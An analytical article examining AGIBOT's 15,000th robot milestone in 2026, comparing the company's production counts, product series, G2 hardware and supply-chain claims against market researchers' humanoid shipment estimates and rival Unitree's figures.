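# AGIBOT's 15,000th robot: what the production milestone shows

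## The 15,000th robot, its maker and the kinds of robot it builds

On 28 June 2026 AGIBOT, a robot maker in Shanghai, announced that its 15,000th robot had come off the production line, less than three months after the 10,000th. The robot was a G2, which has a human-like torso and two arms on a wheeled base. According to AGIBOT (2026), guests at the ceremony included Yao Maoqing, then president of its embodied AI business, and Li Long, general manager of the robotics unit at Longcheer Technology.

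Li was there as the customer. Ye (2026) reported in *智元第15000台具身机器人下线，国产人形机器人形成先发优势*, for the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News*, that Li accepted the robot at the ceremony and that AGIBOT delivered it to a Longcheer factory the same day. English reports sometimes get Longcheer's name wrong, as in Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026), where it is "Hprose". Longcheer designs and builds devices for brands such as Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo. It already had G2s on a tablet line in the southern city of Nanchang, where a six-day public livestream of their work was just ending.

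Yao called the milestone "a reflection of the broader industry's move toward scaled deployment in real-world settings". That is a claim about what happens at customers' sites, but the number counts robots built in AGIBOT's own factory, and it isn't obvious how much about deployment can be inferred from it.

### The company

Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui started AGIBOT, called Zhiyuan in Chinese, in February 2023 in Lingang, a district of Shanghai. Both came from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group. Deng, now chairman and chief executive, had been a senior vice president there, according to the consultant Towson in *AgiBot's Race to Embodied AI Robots at Scale*. Peng, the president and chief technology officer, was born in 1993 and joined Huawei in 2020 through its "Genius Youth" recruitment programme. He worked on AI algorithms in its chip business and left in December 2022.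 He also published videos of machines he had built at home, including a self-balancing bicycle. Press reports often name only Peng as the founder, as Jiang did in 2024 in *Former Huawei 'Genius Youth' recruit launches humanoid robots to rival Tesla's Optimus*. AGIBOT calls Deng the founder and Peng a co-founder.

The company built six prototypes in its first year and began series production in August 2024. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) lists Tencent, JD.com and the carmakers BYD and SAIC among its investors. According to the same report, AGIBOT began the process of listing on the stock market in July 2026, a month after the ceremony. The report predicts that production capability and speed of commercialisation will decide how investors value such firms. AGIBOT therefore had a good reason to publicise the 15,000 figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. In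 August the company promoted Yao to co-founder and co-president, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Adjusts Core Management During Critical IPO Phase* (2026), so his title at the ceremony is out of date.

In AGIBOT's May 2026 release from a Hong Kong conference, Deng called it an "embodied AI foundation model company". AGIBOT doesn't describe itself mainly as a manufacturer. Embodied AI perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot's body. It takes in camera images and readings from the robot's joints, and has to keep producing movements as its surroundings change. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. AGIBOT launched one for robots, GO-1, in March 2025, according to its own timeline.

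AGIBOT claims to develop both the robots' bodies and the models that control them. It sorts the models' tasks into locomotion (moving and balancing), interaction (dealing with people) and manipulation (handling objects). A dancing robot needs mostly locomotion, a receptionist robot interaction, and an assembly-line robot manipulation. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others, and a production count measures only how many bodies the company has built.

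### The three series of humanoids

AGIBOT sells humanoids in three series. The A series (Yuanzheng, or Expedition) is full-size, the X series (Lingxi) is about as tall as a child, and the G series (Jingling, or Genie) runs on wheels. The A3 sizes below come from Humanoid.Guide, an online directory of robots, and the rest come from AGIBOT's store list, its A3 Ultra and X2 store pages, a distributor's copy of its catalogue and the G2 manual.

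| Robot | Moves on | Height | Weight | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | legs | 169 cm | 69 kg | service and interaction with visitors |
| A3 | legs | 173 cm | 55 kg | stage shows, entertainment, research |
| A3 Ultra | legs | 174 cm | 60 kg | long shifts in public and commercial spaces |
| X2 Neo | legs | 131 cm | 35 kg | performances |
| X2 Ultra | legs | 131 cm | 39 kg | tours, reception, events, research |
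| G1 | wheels | 130–180 cm | 150 kg | recording training data, parcel sorting |
| G2 | wheels | 123–180 cm | 185 kg | factory work, logistics, reception, research |

AGIBOT's legged robots mostly work in front of audiences, while its wheeled robots mostly handle goods. The company markets the A3 to event organisers as a dancer, martial artist or brand ambassador, and gives it a designed lifespan of up to three years. The X2 Neo plays programmed movements and can't navigate by itself. Its arms lift 3 kg in certain poses but only 1 kg across their full range, which rules out much factory work. The split isn't strict, since AGIBOT lists the A2-W, a wheeled "flexible manufacturing robot", in its A series, and the G2 can also greet visitors.

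In December 2025, Peng said that entertainment and guided tours remained the most widespread uses of the company's robots, Qiao reported in *AgiBot's 5,000th Robot Rolls Off Production Line* for the Chinese financial news service Yicai. The A and X series made up 3,588 of the first 5,000 robots, according to company figures in Pandaily's *AgiBot's 5,000th Humanoid Robot — the Lingxi X2 — Rolls Off the Line* (2025).

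Prices are hard to find. AGIBOT's store lists the X2 Neo as "price on request" and refers buyers of the A2 Ultra and A3 Ultra to the sales team. Humanoid.Guide lists the X2 at $34,000. It also lists the G2 Max, a stronger version of the G2 for stacking and moving heavy goods, at $135,000, but marks that entry as unverified. If both prices are roughly right, a G2 Max costs about four times as much as an X2, though each counts as one robot in the production total. AGIBOT also sells four-legged robots (the D series) and cleaning robots (the C series).

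### The G2

The Robot Report's *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026) describes the G2 as a wheeled mobile manipulator with a humanoid torso and arms, which is probably the best short description. AGIBOT's *G2 User Manual* (2026), released a month after the ceremony, has the fullest account of the hardware.

The base has four wheels that all steer, so the robot can turn on the spot or move sideways, at up to 1.5 metres a second. Above it, two folding leg joints raise and lower the body, and a three-joint waist bends and twists it. AGIBOT counts 25 joints without hands, while RobotShop, an authorised distributor, counts 26. They probably count the base differently, since the neck, arms and torso account for only 22.

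Each arm has seven joints and a rated load of 5 kg. Every joint contains a torque sensor, which measures the twisting force on it. These sensors help with tasks such as pushing a plug into a socket. If the socket sits half a millimetre to one side of its stored position, an arm that controls only its position jams the plug against the rim. With force measurements, the arm can detect the contact, slide the plug across the surface until the resistance drops, and then push. AGIBOT lists this hole-searching among the G2's functions, along with insertion and aligning one surface against another.

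The manual gives two figures for the arm's precision. Repeatability, ±0.1 mm, is how closely the arm returns to a position it has already visited. Absolute accuracy, ±1 mm, is how closely it reaches a position that the software has only calculated. The base is much less precise. Even in its high-precision mode, it can stop up to 3 cm and 2 degrees off target, and a 2-degree error alone moves the hand at the end of a 70 cm arm by more than 2 cm. A G2 that drives up to a workbench therefore has to find the workpiece again before doing precise work.

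The robot senses mostly with cameras. One in the head and one on each wrist record depth as well as colour, and three fisheye cameras cover the surroundings. Two laser scanners and eight ultrasonic sensors on the base help the robot avoid people and obstacles.

Buyers can choose between two onboard computers. AGIBOT rates the standard one at 500 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers and the stronger one at 2,070 trillion on four-bit numbers. Four-bit arithmetic is less precise and takes less computation, so these ratings don't mean the stronger computer is four times as fast. AGIBOT's 2025 specification sheet lists the stronger computer as Nvidia's Jetson T5000, which is made for robots. Two batteries in the base hold 1,652 watt-hours, enough for about four hours at the rated power of 400 watts. The round-the-clock operation described in the manual requires either staff to swap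 batteries, which they can do without shutting the robot down, or the robot to return to an optional charging dock.

### Why a factory may prefer wheels

*Humanoid Robot Price Break*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the usual reasons for using wheels in industry: they cost less, are more stable and carry heavy loads better. Stability seems the strongest reason. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance even when standing still at a bench, and each object it picks up shifts its centre of mass. The G2 rests on its base. The difference matters most in an emergency, because the G2's stop button cuts power to the joints, and a two-legged robot that loses joint power can topple onto whoever pressed the button.

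A wheeled base also has room for batteries. The G2 carries more than twice the A2's 700 watt-hours and more than three times the X2's 500. The advantage in load is less clear, since AGIBOT also lists 5 kg per arm for the A3 Ultra, which walks. Cost is even harder to check within AGIBOT's range, because the small X2 is the only legged model with a published price.

The drawback of wheels is that the G2 can't climb stairs or cross rough ground. It can cross a ledge of up to 1.5 cm and needs a passage at least 85 cm wide. The manual restricts it to indoor use on flat floors and gives inconsistent limits for ramps, 5% in the safety instructions and 5 degrees (nearly 9%) in the specifications. Most modern factories have flat floors. A theatre or a theme park may not, and customers there are partly paying for a robot with legs.

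### Teleoperation

A G2 at work may be teleoperated, meaning that a person controls it from a distance, typically with a headset and hand controllers. AGIBOT sells equipment for this, and the G2 has a pair of head cameras for the operator to see through. The manual presents teleoperation as a way to do real jobs, with one person switching between several robots when each has only occasional work.

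People also teleoperate robots to produce training data. The operator guides the robot through a task many times while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. Engineers then use the recordings to train a model to choose joint movements based on camera images. AGIBOT's catalogue lists this as a main use of the G1. A robot bought for this purpose can run all day and produce only recordings.

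A robot acting on its own can look the same as one controlled by an operator. At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, AGIBOT showed one robot playing table tennis autonomously and another boxing under an operator's control, and it disclosed the difference in its release that month. When a report from a workplace doesn't say which mode was used, a video of a robot finishing a task isn't enough to establish how good its AI is.

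### From the production line to useful work

Roll-off means that AGIBOT has finished building a robot. AGIBOT may then ship it to a customer or keep it in stock, in a showroom or at one of its own sites. Deployment means that the robot does regular work at the customer's site. Many shipped robots may never be deployed, for instance because a laboratory bought them for experiments, and even a deployed robot may do too little to justify its cost.

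Each of these steps needs separate evidence. The maker's own records can establish that a robot rolled off the line. Confirming a shipment requires a buyer's name or a sale in audited accounts, and it matters whether the buyer is independent of AGIBOT. Evidence of deployment should include the site, the number of robots and the hours they work, preferably from the customer. Judging whether the work is useful requires data on output, errors and how often people step in, all compared with the worker or simpler machine that would otherwise do the job.

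Reports of the milestone conflated these steps almost at once. AGIBOT announced a roll-off, but a day later Zhang (2026), in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, wrote for Yicai that the company had "delivered" its 15,000th humanoid and had "sold" its 10,000th in March. The G2 that went to Longcheer was delivered the day it rolled off the line, but the announcement establishes only the roll-off for the other 14,999 robots. Ye wrote that AGIBOT would deliver the models in bulk to customers in China and abroad, so at least some deliveries were still to come.

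Zhang's article also reports that AGIBOT expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots by the end of 2026 across chip production, car parts, logistics and commercial services. A thousand is a fifteenth of the number it had already built. The forecast leaves out stages, schools and laboratories, so it doesn't count all the robots in use, but it covers most of the kinds of work that Yao's phrase "real-world settings" suggests.

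Zhan Kun, who runs AGIBOT's supply chain, said in a July interview that the main limit on large-scale adoption was finding uses that pay, not manufacturing capacity (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). Li Long, speaking as the customer, told Zhang about a more technical obstacle: the robots can't yet learn a new task from seeing it once, so engineers still have to train the AI for every new application.

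## What the company's production counts show

AGIBOT announced its 1,000th robot in January 2025 and has since held a ceremony for every 5,000. Gasgoo's *First 200 Robots Officially Roll Off Line* (2026) gives exact dates for the first three milestones. Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026), a French summary of a Pandaily report, dates the latest to 24 September. Dividing the number of robots built between two milestones by the number of days between them gives the average daily output.

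| Milestone | Date | Days since previous row | Robots a day | Milestone robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six prototypes | 2023 | – | – | – |
| Volume production starts | August 2024 | – | – | – |
| 1,000th | 6 January 2025 | about 140 | about 7 | – |
| 5,000th | 8 December 2025 | 336 | 12 | X2 |
| 10,000th | 28 March 2026 | 110 | 45 | A3 |
| 15,000th | 28 June 2026 | 92 | 54 | G2 |
| 20,000th | 24 September 2026 | 88 | 57 | A3 Ultra |

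### The pace of production

Daily output rose almost fourfold between 2025 and the following winter, and has grown more slowly since. It rose 20% from winter to spring and 5% from spring to summer. The fourfold rise was probably less sudden than it looks in the table, because the figure of 12 a day is an average over 11 months in which production was presumably growing.

In its release on the 10,000th robot, AGIBOT (2026) claimed a "more than 4×" acceleration and an "exponential growth curve". The exact dates give a factor of 3.8, which is close enough. Exponential growth is a stronger claim because it requires the total to keep doubling in the same amount of time. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 robots took 110 days. At that pace AGIBOT would have reached 20,000 in mid-July, but the second doubling took 180 days. The exponential description fitted the data when AGIBOT published it in March but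 not the later data.

According to the same release, the first 1,000 robots took nearly two years. That figure counts from the company's founding and includes about 18 months before volume production began in August 2024. Counted from then, the first 1,000 took about five months.

In June AGIBOT wrote that it had "further extended this acceleration". Production did speed up. The third batch of 5,000 robots took 92 days and the second took 110, so daily output rose by about 20%. But the second batch's period included the Chinese New Year holiday. If the factory closed for a week, it made about 49 robots a day on the remaining days, and the increase in spring was about 12%.

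The summer gain is too small to mean much, given how imprecise the dates are. CnTechPost's *Chinese startup Agibot reaches 10,000th robot production milestone* (2026) puts the 10,000th roll-off on 30 March, the day of the announcement. AGIBOT handed the 20,000th robot to its buyer, a theme park operator, on 24 September, but may have finished it earlier. At the end of October, Peng Zhihui said only that it had rolled off in September, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). If it rolled off on 1 September, AGIBOT averaged 77 robots a day over the summer, about 40% more than in the spring. That would be a substantial rise, but far from another fourfold jump.

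### Which robots AGIBOT built

At the 5,000th robot, AGIBOT (2025) divided the total among its three series of humanoids, and Gasgoo has the same figures for the 10,000th.

| Series | Built by December 2025 | Built by March 2026 | Added in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full-size, mostly legged) | 1,742 (35%) | 2,126 (21%) | 384 (8%) |
| X (half-size, legged) | 1,846 (37%) | 5,008 (50%) | 3,162 (63%) |
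| G (wheeled) | 1,412 (28%) | 2,909 (29%) | 1,497 (30%) |

The March figures add up to 10,043, probably because AGIBOT counted its robots when it announced the milestone, two days after it produced the 10,000th. The extra 43 robots are about a day's output.

Half of AGIBOT's first 10,000 robots were child-sized X-series machines. The company built an average of about four X robots a day from August 2024 to December 2025, and 29 a day that winter. Production of the G series rose from three a day to nearly 14, while the A series, AGIBOT's full-size humanoids, stayed at between three and four. Based on these rates, the X series accounts for about 70% of the increase in output and the G series for the rest.

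The production counts are mixed evidence for the claim that robots are moving into ordinary work. Most of the growth came from making more X-series robots, which mainly entertain or receive visitors. But output of the G series, which AGIBOT mainly sends to factories, also rose more than fourfold. Some of those G-series robots were probably G1s bought to record training data, but neither source divides the series by model.

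The robots at the ceremonies are a poor guide to the production mix. The 10,000th was an A3, from the series that made up only 8% of that winter's output. In Wallstreetcn's *Agibot Pulls Ahead of Musk This Time* (2026), an interview from the day of the announcement, Peng said that the A3 was not yet shipping in batches and that AGIBOT was still working on many of its software functions. AGIBOT presumably wanted its newest model on stage. The company can evidently count a robot in the total before it is ready to sell that model in volume.

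AGIBOT's announcement of the 15,000th robot gives only the total, with no breakdown by series, as do the reports by Ye, Gasgoo and Zhang. Le Fil Robotique's account of the 20,000th has no breakdown either. The omission matters because the June ceremony focused on factory work, with a G2 on show and a factory customer to receive it. If the G series kept its 30% share of new output, AGIBOT had built about 4,400 G-series robots by then. But the company could also have reached 15,000 by spending the spring mostly making X2s for stage shows.

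It's also unclear whether AGIBOT still counts the same kinds of machine. It called the 5,000th and 10,000th robots "humanoid" in its releases, and its three humanoid series account for all of both totals, so it must have left out its four-legged and cleaning robots. The June release refers to the 15,000th "robot" and lists four-legged and cleaning machines in the company's range. It doesn't suggest that AGIBOT widened the count, but it doesn't rule it out. Growth was so slow in the spring that including a few hundred robot dogs would noticeably change the apparent rate.

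The scope of the count also affects how AGIBOT compares with its rivals. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, announced on 12 August that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids, a figure that excludes wheeled machines, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). At its summer rate, AGIBOT would have built about 17,500 robots by that day including wheeled ones, and perhaps 12,500 without them if the mix was the same as in March. Ye's statement that AGIBOT has always led the world in production volume was therefore doubtful within weeks of the ceremony, even with wheeled robots counted. Both companies were far ahead of the rest of the Chinese industry, where most firms had built between 500 and 1,000 robots by December 2025, as Qiao reported.

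### How AGIBOT raised output

Wang Chuang, a senior vice president at AGIBOT, told Wallstreetcn that getting from the first robot to the 200th in 2024 was the company's "darkest hour". AGIBOT had launched five robots that August, including an A2 priced at over 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and couldn't build enough to meet orders. Its production line was barely standardised, and each robot came out slightly different, so engineers had to tune them one at a time. As the team built more robots, it spent more time on repairs and had less time to build new ones. By the end of the year AGIBOT had sent research staff to the factory floor more than 150 times.

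As AGIBOT went from 200 robots to 1,000, its main problem became the supply of parts. Peng said that AGIBOT had found no mature suppliers of core components that could adapt to its designs and deliver in volume. Firms that could fill an order for one or two hundred joints, gearboxes, hands or batteries delivered late or made parts that varied too much when the order was for thousands. AGIBOT responded by developing parts and production methods with its suppliers.

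The company calls the resulting network the "A-Chain" and describes it as the first standardised supply chain for embodied AI robots. Over 70% of the components come from the Yangtze River Delta, the industrial region around Shanghai, according to Zhang's article for Yicai. AGIBOT requires core suppliers to respond to a problem within half an hour, which is easier when they're nearby. Standard parts help mainly because they're interchangeable. If every elbow joint behaves the same way, a worker can fit any of them and load the same control settings, and engineers no longer have to tune each robot.

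AGIBOT also reorganised its own production. According to OFweek's *AGIBOT Rolls Out Its 10,000th Humanoid Robot* (2026), it tests each process in a pilot factory before using it in the main one, and separate automated lines assemble the joints and inspect every one. AGIBOT and its suppliers switched to powder metallurgy for some joint and transmission parts. Metal powder is pressed in a mould and heated until the grains fuse, so even a complicated part needs little machining.

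Zhang's article gives the most concrete example of an improvement. AGIBOT posted a quality engineer at the supplier of a key G2 part for over three months. The part's first-pass yield, the share that passes inspection the first time without repair, rose from under 60% to over 95%, and production capacity rose fivefold.

The yield of these parts limits how many robots AGIBOT can finish. Suppose each G2 needs one part and the supplier starts 100 a day. At a yield of 60%, AGIBOT can finish at most 60 robots a day, however many arms and wheels it has in stock. At 95%, the same machines and workers supply enough parts for 95 robots, or 58% more. If the supplier also starts five times as many parts, it delivers 475 good ones a day, almost eight times the original number. Zhang's article doesn't specify whether "capacity" means parts started or good parts delivered. If it means good parts, better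 yield accounts for a factor of about 1.6 in the fivefold increase, and the remaining factor of 3.2 must come from more machines, more workers or faster work.

This assumes that the supplier scraps the failures. If it repairs them, it loses time instead. If a part takes one hour to make and two hours to repair, the average good part takes 1.8 hours of work when 60% of parts pass and 1.1 hours when 95% pass, so the same workforce makes 64% more parts at the higher rate. Wang's team had this problem with whole robots in 2024.

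A robot with more joints is also more likely to have a faulty one. The G2 has 25 joints by AGIBOT's count. If each had an independent 95% chance of being sound, only 28% of robots would have no faulty joint. At 99%, the figure would be 78%. This is a good reason to inspect every joint before assembly, since finding and replacing a bad one in a finished robot takes hours of searching and dismantling.

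Yao Maoqing's example concerns one unnamed part from one supplier, and he gave no yield for finished robots. Fixing one part raises output only until another part runs short, so a fivefold gain at this supplier doesn't mean AGIBOT can build five times as many G2s.

### Claimed capacity and actual output

AGIBOT claims far more capacity than it uses. OFweek's March article put that capacity at over 100,000 robots a year, and Ye and Gasgoo repeated the figure in June. In the summer, AGIBOT was building 57 robots a day, or about 21,000 a year, which is about a fifth of the claimed capacity.

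Both June reports call this capacity "order-driven". That probably means AGIBOT and its suppliers believe they could expand to that level if the orders came, not that AGIBOT already has assembly lines for 100,000 robots. Nobody can check whether they could expand that far until the orders come.

Lack of demand is one explanation for the gap. Peng said in March that manufacturing was no longer a bottleneck, and AGIBOT's head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, said much the same in July. Yet Yao told Zhang in June that he spends most of his day on deliveries, supplies, quality control and engineering changes. That would be odd if four-fifths of the company's capacity were idle and a lack of orders were the only constraint. Both accounts may be right, with the X2 short of buyers and the newer G2 short of parts, but AGIBOT hasn't released the figures needed to check.

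The only new plant with a published capacity is much smaller. Gasgoo reported that on 22 May AGIBOT opened a base in Chengdu, in south-western China, with lines for the A and X series and a capacity of several thousand robots a year. The first batch of 200 A2s, A3s and X2s, about four days' output for the whole company, came off the line for the opening. Even 3,000 robots a year would be eight a day, yet AGIBOT's total daily output rose by fewer than three robots between spring and summer, based on the published dates. Either Chengdu was running well below capacity or it took over work that Shanghai had been doing. The second would make sense if AGIBOT built the plant to be near customers or to please a local government, and didn't need the extra volume.

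AGIBOT's forecasts assume much faster production. Wang said in March that the company might reach 100,000 robots by the end of 2027. Starting from 20,000 in September 2026, it would need to average about 173 a day, three times the summer rate of 57. At the summer rate, it would reach only about 46,000. Wang made the forecast conditional on robots working without human control and on worldwide demand, neither of which concerns factory capacity.

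A nearer-term forecast looks more realistic. Xu reports in *AgiBot shipments top 5,100 in 2025* that Zhu Jie, the company's director of government affairs, projected shipments in the "tens of thousands" for 2026. If the summer rate holds until December, AGIBOT will have built slightly under 20,000 robots in the year. It could roughly reach the bottom of Zhu's range by shipping nearly all of them.

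### PrimeBOT's consumer robots

In the autumn, another company in AGIBOT's group began making robots much faster than AGIBOT itself. AGIBOT controls Swancor, a Shanghai maker of composite materials with a robotics subsidiary called PrimeBOT. PrimeBOT launched two consumer robots, the Q1 and T1, on 20 September for companionship, education, and following and filming their owners. It built its 5,000th robot by 25 October and its 10,000th by 8 November, according to Yicai's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026).

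The last 5,000 took two weeks, or 357 a day, over six times AGIBOT's summer rate. This is plausible because in October PrimeBOT put its pace at one robot every two and a half minutes, and at that speed a single line can make 357 in 15 hours. The robots are also much simpler products. Zhang (2026) reported in the *Global Times* article *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that both start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), less than a tenth of the $34,000 that Humanoid.Guide lists for an X2.

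Lens Technology, an electronics manufacturer, builds PrimeBOT's robots under contract, outside AGIBOT's factories. Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) reported in July that a Lens subsidiary and Swancor had formed a partnership and secured orders for both models. Lens already makes electronics in very large numbers, which may explain how PrimeBOT did in seven weeks what took AGIBOT about 19 months from the start of volume production.

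AGIBOT's totals almost certainly exclude PrimeBOT's robots. AGIBOT reached its 15,000th robot nearly three months before the Q1 and T1 went on sale. It reached its 20,000th four days after the launch, so that total could include some early units. But at the end of October, when PrimeBOT had already passed 5,000, Peng still gave AGIBOT's latest milestone as the 20,000th robot in September. Including PrimeBOT's output would have brought the total to over 25,000, which AGIBOT would very likely have announced, since it celebrates every 5,000 robots. PrimeBOT also numbers its robots separately, starting from one.

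By 8 November AGIBOT had probably built about 22,500 robots of its own. Adding PrimeBOT's robots would have raised the total by more than 40%. Including them would also make Wang's forecast easy to meet, since PrimeBOT's November pace amounts to 130,000 robots a year. The meaning of any future AGIBOT milestone will therefore depend on whether it includes consumer robots.

### What an unaudited count can prove

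All of these totals come from AGIBOT, as Le Fil Robotique cautions, but they're probably about right. The milestones are consistent with each other, the breakdowns by series add up, and market researchers' shipment estimates are similar, though researchers may rely partly on what companies tell them. AGIBOT would also find it hard to overstate its production by thousands of robots without its suppliers noticing. It will soon have to face auditors too, because a prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, which it confirmed in Caixin's *AgiBot Begins Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026), would contain audited accounts, including the value of unsold stock. If AGIBOT had built many more robots than it sold, the surplus should show up there.

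Even an honest count depends on how AGIBOT defines a produced robot. The company hasn't said whether it counts a robot when it leaves the assembly line or only after it passes final tests. In 2024, when the team spent much of its time on repairs, those two counts could have differed greatly. The total is also cumulative, so it still includes robots that have been retired. AGIBOT may have retired some of the first thousand, since its oldest production robots are more than two years old and it gives the A3 a designed lifespan of up to three years.

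AGIBOT has also been vague about how many of its robots are working. In March it wrote that "a significant portion" of the 10,000 were active in real-world environments, but gave no number. Le Fil Robotique notes that in September AGIBOT gave no figures for how many robots run continuously, how often they're out of service or how much human operators control them.

AGIBOT seems to accept that counting robots isn't enough. At the October event where Peng confirmed the 20,000th robot, the company introduced a unit called the "Worken", which combines the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and how efficiently they work. A robot in storage or under an operator's control would score zero. Gasgoo reported that AGIBOT was testing the measure at a theme park, a tourist district, a hotel chain and Longcheer, but gave no results.

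## What market researchers' shipment counts show

Market research firms estimate how many humanoid robots each maker ships. These estimates could confirm AGIBOT's own figures, provided the researchers didn't get their numbers from the company.

### How researchers estimate shipments

Humanoid robots have no public register like the ones for cars, so researchers have to estimate the totals from other sources. They typically start with what makers announce or tell them, and with the published accounts of makers listed on a stock exchange. They can then check with suppliers. If one supplier makes all the head cameras for a robot and delivered 2,000 of them in six months, the robot's maker can't have shipped many more than 2,000 robots. It may have shipped fewer, since some of the cameras may be in storage. For small makers that disclose nothing, researchers use a model, such as one that predicts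 shipments from a company's known orders and factory size.

The American firm IDC gives the most detail about its method. It has its own classification of robot hardware, updates each maker's market share every quarter, and has a team in China that tracks about 90% of worldwide humanoid shipments maker by maker. IDC presumably estimates the other 10% with a model. Its description doesn't define a humanoid, though, so it's unclear which wheeled robots count.

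Other firms disclose less. Counterpoint Research (2026) names only its own research service as the source in its August release on the first half of the year. It sells research to the kinds of companies it studies, with clients ranging from smartphone makers to chipmakers. The public summaries of reports by Omdia and Smart Analytics Global give totals and market shares but no method.

### The dispute over 2025

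On 8 January 2026 AGIBOT (2026) announced that Omdia had ranked it first in the world for 2025. Omdia estimated that AGIBOT had shipped 5,168 humanoids, or 39% of about 13,000 worldwide. It put Unitree second with about 4,200, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?*.

Unitree hadn't published a 2025 figure at that point. On 22 January, Unitree (2026) said it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids and built more than 6,500. It said the 5,500 were robots "actually sold and delivered to end customers", not orders, and that it had left out its two-armed wheeled robots. It also advised against adding different types of robot together. Caixin's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026) attributed the dispute to a lack of common standards, with some definitions of embodied AI broad enough to include robotic arms.

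Unitree's figure was about 30% higher than Omdia's estimate (Shen, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*). Unitree was preparing to list in Shanghai, so it had as much reason as AGIBOT to want first place, but its prospectus later supported most of the claim. The prospectus shows that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

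The prospectus also shows that the January statement slightly overstated Unitree's figures. About 300 of the robots that Unitree said it had sold weren't yet recorded as sales in its accounts, and Liao notes that customers still had to accept some of the shipped robots. The production figure in the prospectus is nearly 800 lower than the January one, possibly because the January figure included robots that hadn't yet passed their final tests.

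Unitree's complaint about wheeled robots was justified, since Omdia must have included AGIBOT's. AGIBOT had built 3,588 robots in its mostly legged A and X series by early December. Even at that winter's faster pace, it would have built only about 4,300 by the end of the year, well short of Omdia's count of 5,168. If AGIBOT shipped its series in the same proportions as it built them, about 1,450 of the 5,168 were wheeled G-series robots and about 3,700 were A- or X-series robots.

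Omdia wrongly ranked AGIBOT first because it underestimated Unitree, not because it counted wheeled robots. Unitree's total of 5,511 is higher than AGIBOT's 5,168, even though only AGIBOT's total includes wheeled robots. The definition of a humanoid affects only the size of Unitree's lead in 2025, which was at least 340 robots with wheeled ones included and about 1,800 without them.

Counting only full-size robots could change which company ranks first. IDC estimated that AGIBOT shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, including 1,300 full-size models, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). UBTECH, a listed robot maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year, Liao reported from its accounts. Unitree's best-selling model, the G1, is small and competes with AGIBOT's X series. AGIBOT may therefore have led in full-size robots, with UBTECH close behind, depending on how many larger models Unitree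 sold.

The other research firms didn't agree on which company ranked first either. IDC put AGIBOT ahead of Unitree and counted about 18,000 robots in total. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a total between Omdia's and IDC's, and Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports AGIBOT's share of it as about 31%, or roughly 5,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* puts Unitree first with 34% of humanoids. Its figures imply about 16,400 humanoids in total and 5,600 from Unitree, which is so close to Unitree's own number that Smart Analytics Global may have adopted it.

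Counterpoint counted "installations" for 2025, which may not be the same as shipments. It attributed nearly 5% of them, or almost 800 robots, to Tesla. Omdia estimated that Tesla had shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026). If Tesla used its robots in its own factories, they could count as installed without being shipped to a customer.

### The first half of 2026

Counterpoint, Smart Analytics Global and IDC have each published estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's estimates, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) report IDC's. Two Chinese industry bodies give much higher totals. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims over 30,000,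 according to ChinaTechNews (2026). Zhang Feng, who heads a national humanoid robotics group, gave a figure of over 40,000 at a Beijing conference that Liao covered.

The figures for other makers in the table are what remains after subtracting AGIBOT and Unitree from each total.

| Count | Total | AGIBOT | Unitree | Other makers | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 272% |
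| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 | nearly 300% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 | 432% |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers) | – | – | – | – |
| Zhang Feng's group | over 40,000 (China) | – | – | – | – |

IDC's figures for both leaders are lower than Counterpoint's, but its total is almost 3,000 higher. The difference comes from smaller makers, for which IDC counts more than twice as many shipments as either of the other firms. IDC may define humanoids more broadly, or its team in China may find makers that the other firms miss. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) puts the number of Chinese humanoid makers at over 140, so a count could miss many of them.

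A wider definition can't fully explain IDC's higher count, because IDC had the lowest count a year earlier. Its growth rate of 432% implies about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 for the same months, according to GDN Online, and Counterpoint's growth rate implies about 5,500. Either any extra robots in IDC's total are mostly new to the market, or IDC has changed what it counts.

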